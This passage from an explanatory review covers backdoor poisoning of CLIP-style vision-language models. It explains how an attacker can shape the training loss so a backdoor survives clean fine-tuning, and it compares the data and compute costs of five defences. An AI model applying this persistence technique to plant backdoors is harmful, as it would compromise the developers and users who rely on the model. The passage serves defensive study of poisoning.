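An attacker who controls the training can add two terms to the loss. One keeps the weights close to those of the original model. The other steers them into a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. The paper supports this with a bound on how much one step of clean fine-tuning can change the backdoor's loss, $\mathcal{L}_{bd}$, which is low when the backdoor works:

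$$
\Delta\mathcal{L}_{bd}\le -\eta\, g_{bd}\cdot g_{ft}+\tfrac12\,\kappa\,\eta^2\lVert g_{ft}\rVert^2
$$

Here η is the step size, $g_{bd}$ and $g_{ft}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean fine-tuning loss, and κ measures the curvature of the backdoor loss. If the two gradients point partly in the same direction, the first term is negative. With a small enough step, it outweighs the second, and clean training slightly strengthens the backdoor instead of erasing it. The paper proves that the gradients don't oppose each other if triggered pictures lie close enough to real pictures of the target. Intuitively, anything that improves the model's recognition of bananas also improves its response to the trigger.

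The proof covers only one small step from the poisoned model with the ordinary contrastive loss, not large changes or losses with other terms. PAR is designed to move the model out of the neighbourhood where the bound holds, and InverTune directly trains the neurons that respond to the trigger, so either might succeed where CleanCLIP fails. The paper tested neither, and nobody seems to have published such a test or any other reply since. Chen and colleagues' nine attacks include the original *BadCLIP* but not its successor.

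### The clean data and computing time each method needs

| Method | Clean data | Reported computing time |
|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP | None | About 6% more than ordinary training in its own test; nearly 14 hours in Chen and colleagues' |
| SafeCLIP | None | More than 41 hours in Chen and colleagues' test |
| CleanCLIP | 100,000 pairs for a CC3M model, 250,000 for OpenAI's | Ten passes over the clean pairs for the CC3M model |
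| PAR | 250,000 real pairs, or synthetic ones | Fine-tuning only |
| InverTune | 50,000 ImageNet pictures, with one batch of 64 for the final step | Two searches and 200 training steps on one graphics card |

The methods that change training need no clean data, but the developer has to choose them before knowing whether the dataset is poisoned. They also run throughout training, so the extra computation they need grows with the dataset. SafeCLIP is slow mainly because it makes altered copies of about three quarters of the training data. Even RoCLIP's 6 percent overhead would be a lot of computation for a model trained on 400 million pairs, though its loss of zero-shot accuracy would probably deter developers more.

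Singh and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning takes 100 to 1,000 times fewer resources than training from scratch, and a fine-tuning set of 250,000 pairs is 1/1,600 the size of OpenAI's training set. A developer can therefore repair a model merely suspected of being poisoned, though doing so lowers its accuracy by a few points. Checking that the repair worked is harder, because someone who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate that all these papers report.
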